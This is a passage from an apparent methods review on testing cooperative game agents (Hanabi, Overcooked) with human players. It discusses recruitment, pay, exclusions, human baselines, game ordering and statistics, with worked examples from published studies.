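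Reweighting works only if people with the same label play alike. An expert who answered a Facebook advertisement may know different conventions from an expert in a local club, but the calculation treats them as interchangeable. Reweighting also can't make up for a group that nobody recruited. If an agent is meant for newcomers, two newcomers are far too few to estimate how well it will do, whatever weight they receive.

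In a second experiment, the same researchers invited expert players to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. The experts averaged 22.23 with piKL3, compared with 17.18 for the mixed group and 19.29 for the self-described experts within it. The invited players also had more practice, knew which agent they were playing with and earned money for each point, so the choice of players explains only part of the difference. The researchers warned that the choice of testers strongly affects the scores.

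### Where to recruit

Who will use the agent should determine where researchers recruit players. A company that plans to release a Hanabi agent to the public needs beginners, while a researcher testing whether an agent can follow advanced conventions needs players who use them. In practice, researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to reach, through paid online panels, universities or communities of players.

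Panels are quick and reach a wide range of ages. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their ages ranged from 19 to 72, with a median of 28.5. After a tutorial, each person played one short game of Overcooked with each of six agents, in one of two layouts. The median session took 34 minutes.

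A panel suits Overcooked because people can learn the game from a short tutorial. Hanabi is harder to test this way. The two newcomers in the piKL3 experiment scored zero in five of their six games, and if most games end with a score of zero, even a large difference between agents may not show in the averages. An experimenter who uses a panel for Hanabi can give its members practice games first, but must then describe them as people with that amount of practice, not as newcomers.

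Players recruited from universities are mostly young and used to computers, but not necessarily experienced at the game. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Overcooked agents with 130 people from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Seventy had never played the commercial video game, 28 had played but did not consider themselves skilled, 25 called themselves intermediate and 7 called themselves experts. The average score therefore mostly reflects how novices did, and it would change little if the seven experts did very poorly with an agent.

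A large sample does not make up for missing details about the players. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested Hanabi agents with 241 people. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two agents. Unless a report also gives the players' experience, readers can't tell whether those players resemble the beginners or the intermediates in the piKL3 table. The average scores of those two groups with human experts differ by more than 5 points.

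Communities of players are the best source of experts, but their members may share conventions that outsiders lack. When testers come from one community, a human partner from that community has an advantage, and so does an agent trained on its records. A report should therefore name the sites and channels the testers came from, give the number of people from each, and state whether the agent's training data came from any of these sources.

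Another problem with open invitations is that a few enthusiasts can supply most of the games. Fukushima and colleagues found that two of the 228 people in their collection of games with older rule-based agents had made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. The collection's average per play therefore depends mostly on two people.

A few very active players can distort the average score. If two enthusiasts supply 53% of the games and average 20 points, while the other 226 people average 12, the average per game is 16.2 but the average per person is 12.1. To address this imbalance, Fukushima and colleagues also reported results that weight every participant equally. Experimenters can prevent it by limiting how many games each person plays. Either way, readers need to know how many games the most active players contributed.

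### Rules tests and measures of skill

A person who has misunderstood the rules can spoil a game with any partner. Researchers usually try to prevent this by teaching the rules before play. Li and colleagues gave their players written instructions and a trial game, and Zhang and colleagues began with a tutorial round. Some players may still misunderstand the rules after being taught, so an experimenter may add a short test. For Hanabi, the experimenter could ask which cards a hint must point out, or whether a red 3 is playable when the red stack is at 1.

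People who fail a rules test are likely to be the least experienced, so removing them raises the average score and means the result applies only to people who can pass. Removing just the two newcomers from the piKL3 experiment would have raised the average with human experts from 14.54 to 15.08. If an agent is meant for the public, it is better to let people study the rules and retake the test than to turn them away. The report should include the questions, the pass mark and the number of people who failed.

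Several of these studies measure skill by asking people to rate themselves. This is easy, but the labels mean different things in different studies. In the study by Li and colleagues, experts were students who rated themselves expert at a commercial cooking game. The human partners in the piKL3 experiment had to have played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, while its expert testers only had to say that they had played extensively. Hours played, number of games and a list of the conventions a person knows are easier to compare.

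Self-ratings may also miss differences in how people play. One agent tested by Zhang and colleagues internally estimates its partner's skill during the game. The researchers read out this estimate using a classifier trained on artificial partners at different stages of training. On average, the people it grouped with the most fully trained partners reported the most experience, but the classifier's results and the self-ratings matched only loosely. The mismatch may arise partly because the classifier was not trained on human play and partly because some people misjudge their own ability.

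A practice game with a fixed partner would measure skill more directly. That partner should not be one of the agents under test, because a high score might then reflect how well the person suits that agent rather than how well they play. The experimenter should also measure skill before the test games begin. Someone who has just lost three games with a poor agent may rate themselves a beginner, and the agent would then appear to have failed with beginners.

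An experimenter who knows players' skill in advance can set a quota for each skill group. The piKL3 experiment had no quotas and ended up with 23 intermediates but only 14 experts and 2 newcomers. A quota of 20 people per group would have required 80 testers and given every group a usable average. Recruitment takes longer with quotas because it has to continue until the rarest group is full.

Quotas also make the plain average misleading. With equal numbers of beginners, intermediates and experts, the averages from the piKL3 table are 15.6 points with human experts and 17.4 with piKL3, but few real groups of players have that mix. The experimenter should report each group separately and weight the groups by their shares among the intended users. Those shares need a source, such as a website's membership records. If nobody knows them, it is more honest to give results for several plausible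 mixes than a single average.

### Pay

Pay affects who signs up as well as how they play. A gift card of $40 or $80 for less than an hour may attract people with little interest in Hanabi, while an unpaid invitation mostly attracts enthusiasts. Zhang and colleagues paid everyone $11, an average of $19.46 an hour. A flat fee is simple and does not penalise players paired with a poor agent, but it gives people no financial reason to try hard.

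Some researchers add a bonus. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), Overcooked players from Prolific and a similar panel, CloudResearch, received $7 plus up to $3 depending on their performance. Li and colleagues paid 50 yuan plus 5 yuan for each of five layouts in which a player reached a target score. A player who has already passed the target can relax, and one who is stuck with a weak partner may give up.

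Payment per point avoids that problem. In the second piKL3 experiment, experts earned $0.60 for each point, so a perfect game paid $15 and a strike-out paid nothing. A player with 15 points and one life left would risk $9 by playing a doubtful card. This gives players a reason to care about the published scoring rule, and probably makes them more cautious than a flat fee would. Scores from the two kinds of payment are therefore not strictly comparable, even with the same agent and similar players.

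The method can also be expensive. The 224 games in that experiment would have cost about $2,900, or $13 a game, at the averages reported for the two agents. In the first experiment, which had 168 games, gift cards for the 56 testers would have cost between $2,240 and $4,480, not counting the payments to the human experts.

However players are paid, they should know the terms before they play, and the report should give the full payment formula. The formula should cover what happens after a strike-out or a technical failure, and whether someone who leaves early receives anything. The first piKL3 experiment gave gift cards only to testers who completed their games. Such a rule discourages people from leaving, but it can also keep someone in the study who has stopped trying.

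### Exclusions and dropouts

Researchers often exclude participants who seem not to have taken the study seriously. Li and colleagues recruited 148 people and excluded 18 (12%) for reasons such as incomplete answers or ratings of zero for everything. They reported these numbers and reasons, so readers can judge how much the exclusions could affect the results. Excluding people because of their ratings is risky, because someone who gives an agent the lowest possible marks may simply have disliked it.

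Studies can lose much more data than this. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports data from 119 people, each of whom played with three agents in one of three layouts. The researchers excluded inactive players' games from the scores and survey answers from people who failed trap questions, which check whether someone is reading.

Their statistics indicate how many people remained. In a standard analysis of this design, the second number in brackets after F equals 2 × (number of people − 3). The result for team scores is F(2, 166), which gives 86 people, or 72% of the original group. The result for how smoothly the team worked together is F(2, 122), which gives 64 people, or 54%.

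Removing inactive players is reasonable if they were never interested, but some people may stop playing because of the agent. Suppose an Overcooked agent keeps blocking 20 of 100 players, who give up and score 20 points each, while the other 80 score 100 each. The agent's average is 84, but it rises to 100 if the experimenter removes the inactive players. A second agent that scores 90 with everybody would be 6 points ahead before the exclusions and 10 points behind after them.

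The safest exclusion rules use only what a person did before meeting any of the agents, such as failing a rules test or being inactive in the tutorial. If inactivity during games with the agents has to count, the experimenter should define it beforehand and report the results with and without the excluded games. The number of exclusions for each agent also matters, because an agent with many inactive partners may have caused the inactivity.

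Dropouts create the same bias without any decision by the experimenter. If people can leave after any game, those who had a bad time are likely to leave first, so later games come from players who got on well with their partners. In the dataset that Fukushima and colleagues used, a randomly chosen agent joined each game, but 122 of the 228 people played with only one of the three agents and 48 played with all three. Comparing the agents' averages therefore partly compares different groups of people.

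A report should give the numbers of people who signed up, passed any test, began the first game and finished the last, and the agent each dropout was playing with when they left. Some missing games are harmless. Technical faults on the platform left the second piKL3 experiment with 111 games for one agent and 113 for the other, a difference that could hardly have changed the result.

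## Comparing the agent with a human partner and with solo play

Researchers usually compare the agent's score with a human partner's, because nobody can calculate a real person's ceiling. If people average 15 points with the agent and 17 with each other, the agent is the worse partner for them, whatever the ceiling is. In games where one player can do all the work, researchers also need to know what each player would have scored alone.

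### What the comparison must hold constant

The gap between the average human-human score and the average human-AI score measures the effect of the partner only if nothing else differs. Ideally, the same people play with both kinds of partner. Someone who scores 3 points above average with every partner then raises both averages equally, so the gap stays the same.

Both conditions also need the same rules, time limit, screen layout and scoring. If human pairs keep their points after a strike-out and human-AI pairs score zero, the human partner gains an advantage unrelated to how well the pairs played. The order of partners matters too, because people who always play with the human partner last have had more practice by then.

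It is harder to keep players from knowing whether their partner is a person or a program. People who know that their partner is a program may give simpler hints or take fewer risks, so the human partner should play through the same interface as the agent, without chat. The two people should also not have agreed on a strategy beforehand, since an agent paired with a new player has no chance to do so. Strangers from one community may still share conventions, so it helps to ask all players which ones they use and report how often partners matched.

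Even in a careful design, a human pair contains two members of the player pool, while a human-AI pair contains only one. Suppose a pair's score is the sum of what its members contribute, and the agent contributes 9 points. In a pool where people contribute 8 each, human pairs average 16 and human-AI pairs 17. In a stronger pool where people contribute 11 each, human pairs average 22 and human-AI pairs 20. The same agent is 1 point ahead in the first pool and 2 points behind in the second, so researchers who describe an agent as "better than a human partner" should always name the pool.

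### Four kinds of human partner

| Human partner | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| A stranger from the same pool | Do these people score more with the agent or with each other? |
| An expert stranger | Can the agent replace a skilled partner who does not know the player? |
| A familiar partner | How far is the agent from an established partnership? |
| Other people, in archived games | Is the agent's score within the usual range for that community? |

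The result can depend heavily on which human partner the agent is compared with. In the earlier example of players split evenly between two hint conventions, pairs average 20 points if their conventions match and 8 if they clash. Strangers match half the time, so they average 14. Familiar partners who have settled on one convention average 20. The compromise agent averages 15 with everyone, which is 1 point better than a stranger and 5 points worse than a familiar partner.

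An expert is not necessarily the best partner for everyone. In the piKL3 experiment, human experts did better than the agent with other experts but worse with beginners. The result also depends on which expert takes part, so a baseline from a single expert is weak evidence of how experts in general would do.

An experimenter could recruit people who already play together and have each of them play with their usual partner, with a stranger from another pair and with the agent. The difference between their scores with the usual partner and with the stranger shows how much familiarity helps, and therefore how much an agent might gain by getting to know its partner.

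Archived games are nearly free and plentiful, but they were played by other people, often under a different scoring rule. An agent that averaged 19 points at two-player Hanabi would be above the human level in the Board Game Arena archive (15.88) but below that in the hanab.live archive (23.09).

### The same people with both kinds of partner

The Hanabi study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* comes close to the ideal arrangement, because the same 94 students played with another person and with two agents. One agent, Piers, follows rules derived from human play. The other, a version of Rainbow, learned the game by playing with Piers. The students could communicate only through the game's hints, and they learned whether a partner was human only after finishing their two games with that partner.

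Participants played in two sessions, one with the human partner and one with the agents. Two of the four possible orders began with the human partner and two with the agents. In each pair, one order put Piers before Rainbow and the other reversed them. Practice therefore did not consistently favour one kind of partner.

This design can show whether the same people score more points with one partner than another, and how many of them do. The researchers instead used it to validate two questionnaires about cooperation and left the link between ratings and task performance to future work. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the cooperativity of human partners at 4.1, Piers at 3.7 and Rainbow at 2.4. The gap between human partners and Piers was small, and it was not statistically significant on the second questionnaire, which measured the feeling of being a team.

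These ratings cannot replace scores. The students learned whether their partner was a person or Piers before they filled in the questionnaires, so some of the small difference in ratings may reflect attitudes to machines.

A study that copies the design to compare scores should count each human game once. If 94 people each play two games with each type of partner, they play 188 games with each agent, but only 94 games between people if the participants partner each other. Both members of a human pair receive the same score, so entering it twice would make the human average look more precise than it is.

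### One expert and eight players

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) used an expert stranger as the human partner. They were testing CoMeDi, a method that generates partners with incompatible strategies and then trains one agent on all of them. Twenty-five people recruited through Prolific played 40-second games of Overcooked with four agents. In the Coordination Ring layout, they delivered an average of 3.68 soups with the CoMeDi agent and between 2.08 and 2.48 with the other three.

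Eight other people played the same layout in person with a human expert who had trained to adapt to different styles, and they averaged 3.25 soups. Sarkar and colleagues concluded that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance (p = 0.045).

The two groups differed in more than their partner. The eight people who played with the expert came from a different source than the 25, knew that they were playing with a person, and had already played with all the agents. That extra practice should have raised the expert's score, so it cannot explain CoMeDi's lead, but a difference in skill between the two groups could.

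The researchers could have avoided this problem by comparing each person's scores with CoMeDi to the same person's scores with the expert, since all eight people had played with both. The published test instead treats the two sets of scores as coming from unrelated groups.

In Cramped Room, a simpler version of the CoMeDi agent also outscored the expert. Both agents may be very good, or the expert may have been a modest partner in that layout. A second expert would have helped distinguish these explanations. The experiment shows that 25 people scored more with CoMeDi than eight others did with one expert, which is a narrower finding than human-level performance.

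### Separate groups of people

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used separate groups throughout. Its game is only partly cooperative. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both approach the same crossing. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, both lose their remaining points, and the pedestrian loses a further 150 and the car a further 100.

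The researchers recorded 96 people playing 3,456 games with each other. They then recruited 24 other people to play with four agents. The best agent imitated a language model given instructions based on three patterns in successful human games, such as letting the player with the better starting position go first. Together, this agent and its human partner scored 43% higher than human pairs.

The other published figures show how the gain was shared. The agent's own score was 24% above the human average, and its human partners averaged 68 points. If x is the average score of a person playing with another person, then

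1.43 × 2x = 1.24x + 68

which gives x ≈ 42. Human pairs therefore averaged about 84 points together and human-AI pairs about 120. Most of the 36-point gain went to the human partners, who scored about 26 points more than people did with each other.

A small drop in the number of collisions could produce the whole gain. If a pair scores 125 points in a game without a collision and −250 in a game with one, preventing one collision in every ten games would raise the average by 37.5 points. The 43% figure may therefore reflect the agent avoiding occasional collisions rather than making ordinary crossings much smoother.

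Yang and colleagues matched the two groups well in some respects. Each had equal numbers of men and women, and of people under and over 30, and nobody knew who or what their partner was. But the 96 people played 108 rounds each and the 24 played 72. The researchers also paid the 96 according to how their individual scores ranked, which gave both members of a human pair a reason to cross first, even when giving way would have been better for them jointly. That incentive may explain some of the gap. A purely cooperative game avoids the problem because partners cannot outscore each other.

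With separate groups, researchers can compare averages if the groups are equally skilled, but they cannot tell how many people would do better with the agent than with a person. They can check the groups' skill by having everyone play some games with the same fixed program. The 96 people played a third of their rounds with a rule-based program. If the 24 had done so too, a difference between the groups' scores with that program would have revealed a difference in skill.

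### Was Cyclone a better partner than a human?

Kantack suggested that Cyclone might be a better ally than a human. The evidence is a chart of average scores from the agent's development. Human pairs averaged 17 points, two copies of the final agent averaged 20.1, and a person paired with the agent averaged more than either.

The human games in that chart came from only two people, as Kantack acknowledged. They form a single pair, so the average of 17 describes how well those two played together. If their conventions clashed, almost any sensible agent might have been a better partner for both.

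Kantack did not identify the two people. If he was one of them, the agent may also have had an advantage with him, because it had trained with an imitation of his play.

The later competition gives a better idea of how Cyclone plays with strangers. Cyclone averaged 16.5 with 21 new people, at least 3.6 points lower than in the development games. The competition had no human pairs, so it cannot show whether those 21 people would have done better with each other. Comparing the 16.5 with the human pairs' 17 from development is no more valid, since the players were different, though it would make Cyclone look like the worse partner.

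The organisers could have added a human baseline by having each of the 21 people play two games with other members of the group. This would have required only 21 more games, on top of the 294 they had planned with the seven agents.

### Why a human baseline is not a ceiling

Any strategy that a person can play is also a possible strategy for an agent. Imagine an agent that picks a random member of a large pool before each game and imitates that person perfectly. Its average would equal the average of strangers from the pool. Some members are better partners than others, so an agent that always imitated the best of them would do at least as well, and an agent need not imitate anyone. This gives an order:

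average of strangers ≤ average with the pool's best partner ≤ group ceiling ≤ average of the individual ceilings

An agent that matches the average of strangers is therefore as good a partner as a typical member of the pool. Such an agent may be useful to someone who has nobody to play with, but matching the average does not show how much better an agent could do.

The average score of familiar pairs cannot exceed the average of the individual ceilings, but it can exceed the group ceiling, because each familiar partner suits one particular person. In the example with two conventions, familiar pairs average 5 points more than the group ceiling. Critics who fault a fixed agent for scoring below familiar pairs may therefore be expecting a score that no fixed agent can reach.

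An agent can also match a human baseline while playing badly. Beginners in the piKL3 experiment averaged only about 9 points with human experts, so an agent could equal that score while losing more than half of its games. An agent that averages 21 points with players who average 23 with human partners is a worse partner than those humans but still plays well. A test report should give the scores themselves as well as the difference from the baseline.

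In the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, two copies of the CoMeDi agent delivered an average of 5.36 soups. The agent averaged 3.68 with people, and the human baseline, an expert playing with people, averaged 3.25. Like the self-play records in Hanabi, 5.36 is not a ceiling for human-AI pairs, but it shows that the kitchen allows far more soups than either kind of pair delivered.

### What each player can do alone

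Solo scores matter in most Overcooked layouts, where one cook can deliver soups alone, but not in Hanabi, where a player without hints has to guess which cards to play and soon loses all three lives.

Sarkar and colleagues had each of their 25 participants play two games alone in each layout before meeting the agents, and drew the average solo score as a line across their charts. An agent whose human partners score below this line is worse than no partner. However, the solo games always came first, when people had the least practice in that layout, so part of any improvement over the solo score may come from learning the controls. Adding solo games after the games with agents would make it possible to separate the effect of practice from the effect of the agent.

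The agent needs a solo test too. Suppose a person delivers two soups alone, the agent delivers three alone, and together they deliver three and a half. The pair delivers one and a half soups more than the person alone, but only half a soup more than the agent alone. If the pair had delivered two and a half, they would have beaten the person's solo score but not the agent's. One of the 25 participants commented that CoMeDi could have reached the same score in Cramped Room by itself.

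If the pair delivers about as many soups as the two players' solo scores combined, they may simply be working side by side without getting in each other's way. A higher total suggests that they have found a better way to divide the work. The combined solo score is only a rough guide, because two cooks share the same pots and may run out of room before they reach it.

### Measuring how players rely on each other

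Solo scores show whether a partner helps, but not how. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure based on the players' actions. It describes each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true or false. For example, putting an onion on an empty counter makes "onion on counter" true and "counter empty" false. Picking up the onion requires "onion on counter" to be true.

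Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first creates a condition that the second needs. The measure counts such a pair as constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object involved must end up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a delivered soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Passing an onion back and forth therefore earns no credit. In Overcooked, constructive interdependence mostly means useful handovers across a counter.

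Biswas and colleagues tested four agents with students from their university. Of the 36 students they recruited, five took part in a pilot and 31 in the final study. The pairs played in Forced Coordination, where every soup needs both players, and in Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the middle counter saves walking but is optional. The researchers also counted chances to cooperate, such as a person putting an onion where the agent could take it, and how often the agent failed to respond.

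| Agent | Layout | Average score | Constructive handovers | Openings the agent did not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
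| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the score is a weak indicator of cooperation. Pairs with COLE scored more than three times as much as pairs with FCP, but made only about one more handover per game. The correlation between score and constructive handovers was 0.19, compared with 0.81 in Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues concluded that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation only where the task requires both players.

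The high correlation in Forced Coordination is almost entirely a result of the floor plan. One player can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the serving area, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup. Dividing scores by the 20 points earned per soup, COLE's pairs delivered an average of 2.84 soups and made 4.0 handovers per soup, while the other agents' pairs made between 3.9 and 4.0. Counting handovers in this layout is therefore nearly the same as counting soups, and adds little information beyond the score. In Counter Circuit, the same calculation gives between 0.4 and 0.9 handovers per soup, so the handover count does add information there.

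Games between programs illustrate this, and differences between human players cannot affect the results. Two copies of COLE playing together scored 120 points in Counter Circuit, as did two copies of HSP, but the COLE pair made 10.2 constructive handovers and the HSP pair made 1.8.

A low count does not always mean that players cooperated badly. Players who rarely pass anything may have divided the kitchen sensibly, and the measure does not count stepping aside to let a partner through. Some of the unused openings may not have been meant for the partner, since people also put onions down to free their hands.

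The researchers tested whether the agents could join in when a partner repeatedly offered onions, by pairing each agent with a program that kept placing them on the middle counter in Counter Circuit. COLE made 0.6 constructive handovers per game, compared with 4.4 when both players followed the passing strategy. HSP and FCP made none and scored zero. The agents therefore missed useful offers, at least from this program.

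The study had no human pairs, so it is less clear how much cooperation to expect with people. If two students from the same university also made about one handover per game in Counter Circuit, the agents' low counts would be typical of how people play that layout, whereas five would mean that the agents were limiting teamwork that students readily manage with each other.

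## Arranging the games

A poor schedule can favour one agent over another, even if the experimenter has chosen the players and the human baseline carefully. People improve with practice and some decks are harder than others, so an agent that gets more of the late games or the easy decks will look better than it is.

### All the agents or one agent per person

In a crossover design, each person plays with every agent. If each agent plays with a separate group instead, differences in skill between the groups affect the comparison. For example, if people's average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap in skill between two random groups of 20 has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between the two agents in either piKL3 experiment.

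Separate groups make sense when one condition would permanently change how people play. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested whether explanations from an Overcooked agent helped its human partner. One group got no explanations, one got them as text and one as audio. A person who has learned from the explanations cannot forget them before a game without any. The researchers assigned people in blocks of six, two to each condition, so the group sizes could not differ by more than two.

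A full crossover takes too long when there are many agents. Li and colleagues had five to compare, so each person played with COLE, the researchers' own agent, and one of the other four. All 130 people tested COLE, but only about 32 tested each of the other agents. This arrangement suits researchers who mainly want to know whether a new agent does better than the old ones. It is weaker for comparing two of the old agents, because different people played with them.

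Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, spread their 241 players more evenly by having each person play with two of eight agents, chosen at random. That gives about 60 people per agent but only eight or nine for each of the 28 possible pairs of agents. Zhang and colleagues used only one short game per agent, so each person's session could include all six of their agents.

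### Learning and carry-over

People can form a convention within a few attempts. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) lists the choices that pairs of people made on their first and fifth tries in each of six situations. For four pairs, the partners' choices differed in five of the 24 first tries and in none of the 24 fifth tries.

Learning does not always show in the score. In the Overcooked studies in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs delivered more dishes from one game to the next, while human-AI pairs delivered about the same number. But the people in the human-AI pairs made a growing share of the deliveries, so they had changed how they played. The order of the games may therefore still matter even when the average score is flat.

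The usual remedy is to vary the order of the agents. Tossing a coin to decide which agent each person plays with first works well in a large study, but in a study of 20 people it produces a split of 14 to 6 or worse about 12% of the time. If people score 2 points more in their second game, a 14 to 6 split gives one agent a lead of 0.8 points in average score just because of the order. Alternating the starting agent from one person to the next avoids this.

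With more agents, a short list of orders can still balance the effects of practice and the immediate influence of the previous partner. For four agents, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put each agent once in every position and once directly after each of the others. The experimenter gives each order to a quarter of the players.

That influence, called carry-over, is harder to remove than the effect of practice. Li and colleagues noticed that one agent, MEP, always travelled counterclockwise around the Coordination Ring kitchen, and that people easily adapted to it. Someone who has just learned that route may keep to it in the next game and run into an agent that goes the other way.

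Balancing the order of the agents cancels carry-over only if the carry-over is equally strong in both directions. Suppose people would average 15 points in a first game with either agent A or agent B. Playing with A first gives them a habit that lowers their later score with B by 4 points, while playing with B first doesn't affect their score with A. If half the people start with each agent, A averages 15 and B averages (15 + 11) / 2 = 13. A appears to be 2 points better, although newcomers would do equally well with either.

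The problem would show in the first games, where both agents average 15. An experimenter should therefore report scores separately for each position in the order, even though comparing only the first games means comparing separate groups with half the data. A break or a game with a neutral partner may also weaken the habit. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, the human partner could not serve as this neutral partner, because the students met both agents in the same session.

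### One game or many

If each person plays a single game with each agent, the scores show how well the agents play with a stranger. Someone who will use the same agent every week needs to know how scores change as the two keep playing together, and this can change which agent is better. Suppose agent A averages 16 points in every game, while agent B starts at 12 and gains a point per game until it reaches 20. A has the higher average in sessions of up to eight games, the two are level at nine, and B is ahead in longer sessions.

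The second experiment in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* used repeated play. Experts alternated between two agents, piKL3 and BR-BC, for up to 20 games, and each expert's first agent was random. Strike-outs scored zero.

| Agent | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR-BC | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.5% |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.9% |

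The researchers reported p = 0.097 for the difference in scores and p = 0.058 for the difference in perfect games, and called both results suggestive. The first value can be reproduced from the averages and their standard errors:

(22.23 − 21.21) / √(0.52² + 0.59²) ≈ 1.30

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.30 about 9.7% of the time, so the published value matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether piKL3 is better. The researchers had expected piKL3 to be better, but a two-sided test would give p = 0.19.

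The same calculation treats the 224 games as unrelated, although they came from a limited number of experts who played with both agents. Comparing each expert's scores with piKL3 to the same expert's scores with BR-BC would have made better use of the design.

Switching agents after every game spreads tiredness and general practice evenly over the agents, but it also interrupts people who are getting used to one of them. Siu and colleagues instead had each person play four games with one agent and then four with another. A block of games gives people time to adapt, but they start the second block with all the practice from the first, so the order of the agents has to vary between people.

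Some agents also learn from one game to the next. *CooT* (2025) presents an Overcooked agent that uses its earlier games with a person to adjust to that person. Thirty-six people played eight short games in a row with each of four agents, so the CooT agent had earlier games to learn from. A test with one short game per agent would have missed most of this adjustment.

A longer game can serve a similar purpose. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, each person played one game of 2,400 timesteps with each agent, whereas many earlier Overcooked studies used 400 or 600. The researchers chose the longer game to see the agents adapt during play and to make the scores less random.

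### Practice games

Siu and colleagues left the first game of each block out of their analysis. This removes some of the confusion of a first meeting, but it also discards a quarter of the games, and the remaining scores come only from people who have already played with the agent once. If people average 12, 15, 16 and 16 points in four games with an agent, the overall average is 14.75 with the first game and 15.67 without it. A researcher studying play between strangers should therefore keep the first game.

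People can instead practise before they meet any of the agents. In Overcooked they can practise alone, as in the single-player tutorial in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. In Hanabi they need a partner, and they may carry that partner's conventions into later games. If the partner uses colour hints to mean "play this card", practice prepares people for an agent that does the same. Practising with several partners who follow different conventions reduces this bias.

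In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) let people practise for as long as they liked. This helps slow learners catch up, but some people will finish practice with much more experience than others, so the experimenter should record how long each person practised. Whatever the rule on practice, the experimenter should decide which games count before seeing any scores.

### Hiding the partner's identity

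It is easy to hide the agents' names from the players. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), people knew that their partner was an AI but not which method had produced it. Players in *CooT* could tell the agents apart only by colour, and players in the study by Li and colleagues could do so only by the colour of the chef's hat. Fixed colours, like the fixed labels in the Johns Hopkins contest, suit studies where people play with the same agent repeatedly. For one-off games, a new label each time makes it harder for people to recognise an agent.

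It is harder to hide that the partner is a machine. People soon recognize an agent that replies instantly, or always after exactly three seconds, as a machine. The pauses in the first piKL3 experiment addressed this problem and also helped to hide the difference in the two agents' computing times. Pauses hide that difference completely only if the shortest pause is longer than the slowest agent's computing time.

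Players can also learn about the cards from an agent's pauses. If an agent waits longer over close decisions, as both agents did in that experiment, an attentive player might infer from a long pause that there were several useful hints to choose from. Drawing each pause at random from a record of human response times, regardless of the position, would avoid this.

Sheng and Paleja removed the timing cue. Their version of Overcooked advanced only when every player had chosen an action, so no agent could seem unnaturally quick. This also removed the time pressure, which is part of what makes the ordinary game difficult, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

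Even with perfect timing, an agent's moves may reveal that it isn't human. Fukushima and colleagues cite a Hanabi study with 246 completed surveys. One agent in the study chose hints for what they would imply beyond their literal content, and 41% of the people who played with it thought it was human. Only 24% thought a simpler agent was human. A study that tries to conceal that a partner is a machine should therefore end by asking people what they thought their partner was, and report the answers for each agent.

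### Shared decks and the Other-Play experiment

In a small study, luck with the cards can hide a difference between agents. Researchers who test programs with other programs can remove much of this luck by reusing the same decks. In *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017), every agent under test played the same 200 shuffled decks, from the same seats and with the same partners. But a person who played the same deck with several agents would remember the cards.

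Hu and colleagues got around this by giving each of 20 decks to two people, one for each of the two agents they were comparing. They were testing Other-Play, a training method that randomly relabels the card colours for each player so that no colour can acquire a private meaning. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, knowing nothing about either agent's strategy or training. The researchers alternated which agent came first.

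| | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
| Games ending in a strike-out | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. To test the result, the researchers asked how likely such a one-sided outcome would be if neither agent had an advantage. Leaving out the ties, each of the remaining 18 decks is then like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 15 or more wins is

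(816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 2¹⁸ = 988 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0038

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of winning exactly 15, 16, 17 and 18 decks. This agrees with the published p = 0.004. Counting the ties as decks that the Other-Play agent failed to win gives p = 0.021, so the conclusion does not depend on leaving them out.

Both agents played with the same decks, so neither had easier shuffles. Games with the same deck could still differ, because players draw only after playing or discarding a card. Once two games diverge, the same card can go to different players.

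The test also leaves a difference between people in every comparison. Suppose the Other-Play agent is worth 4 points more than the self-play agent, player A scores 3 points more than player B, deck 2 is 2 points harder than deck 1, and everyone gains 1 point in their second game. Two people could then produce these scores:

| | First game, deck 1 | Second game, deck 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | Other-Play: 17 | Self-play: 12 |
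| Player B | Self-play: 10 | Other-Play: 13 |

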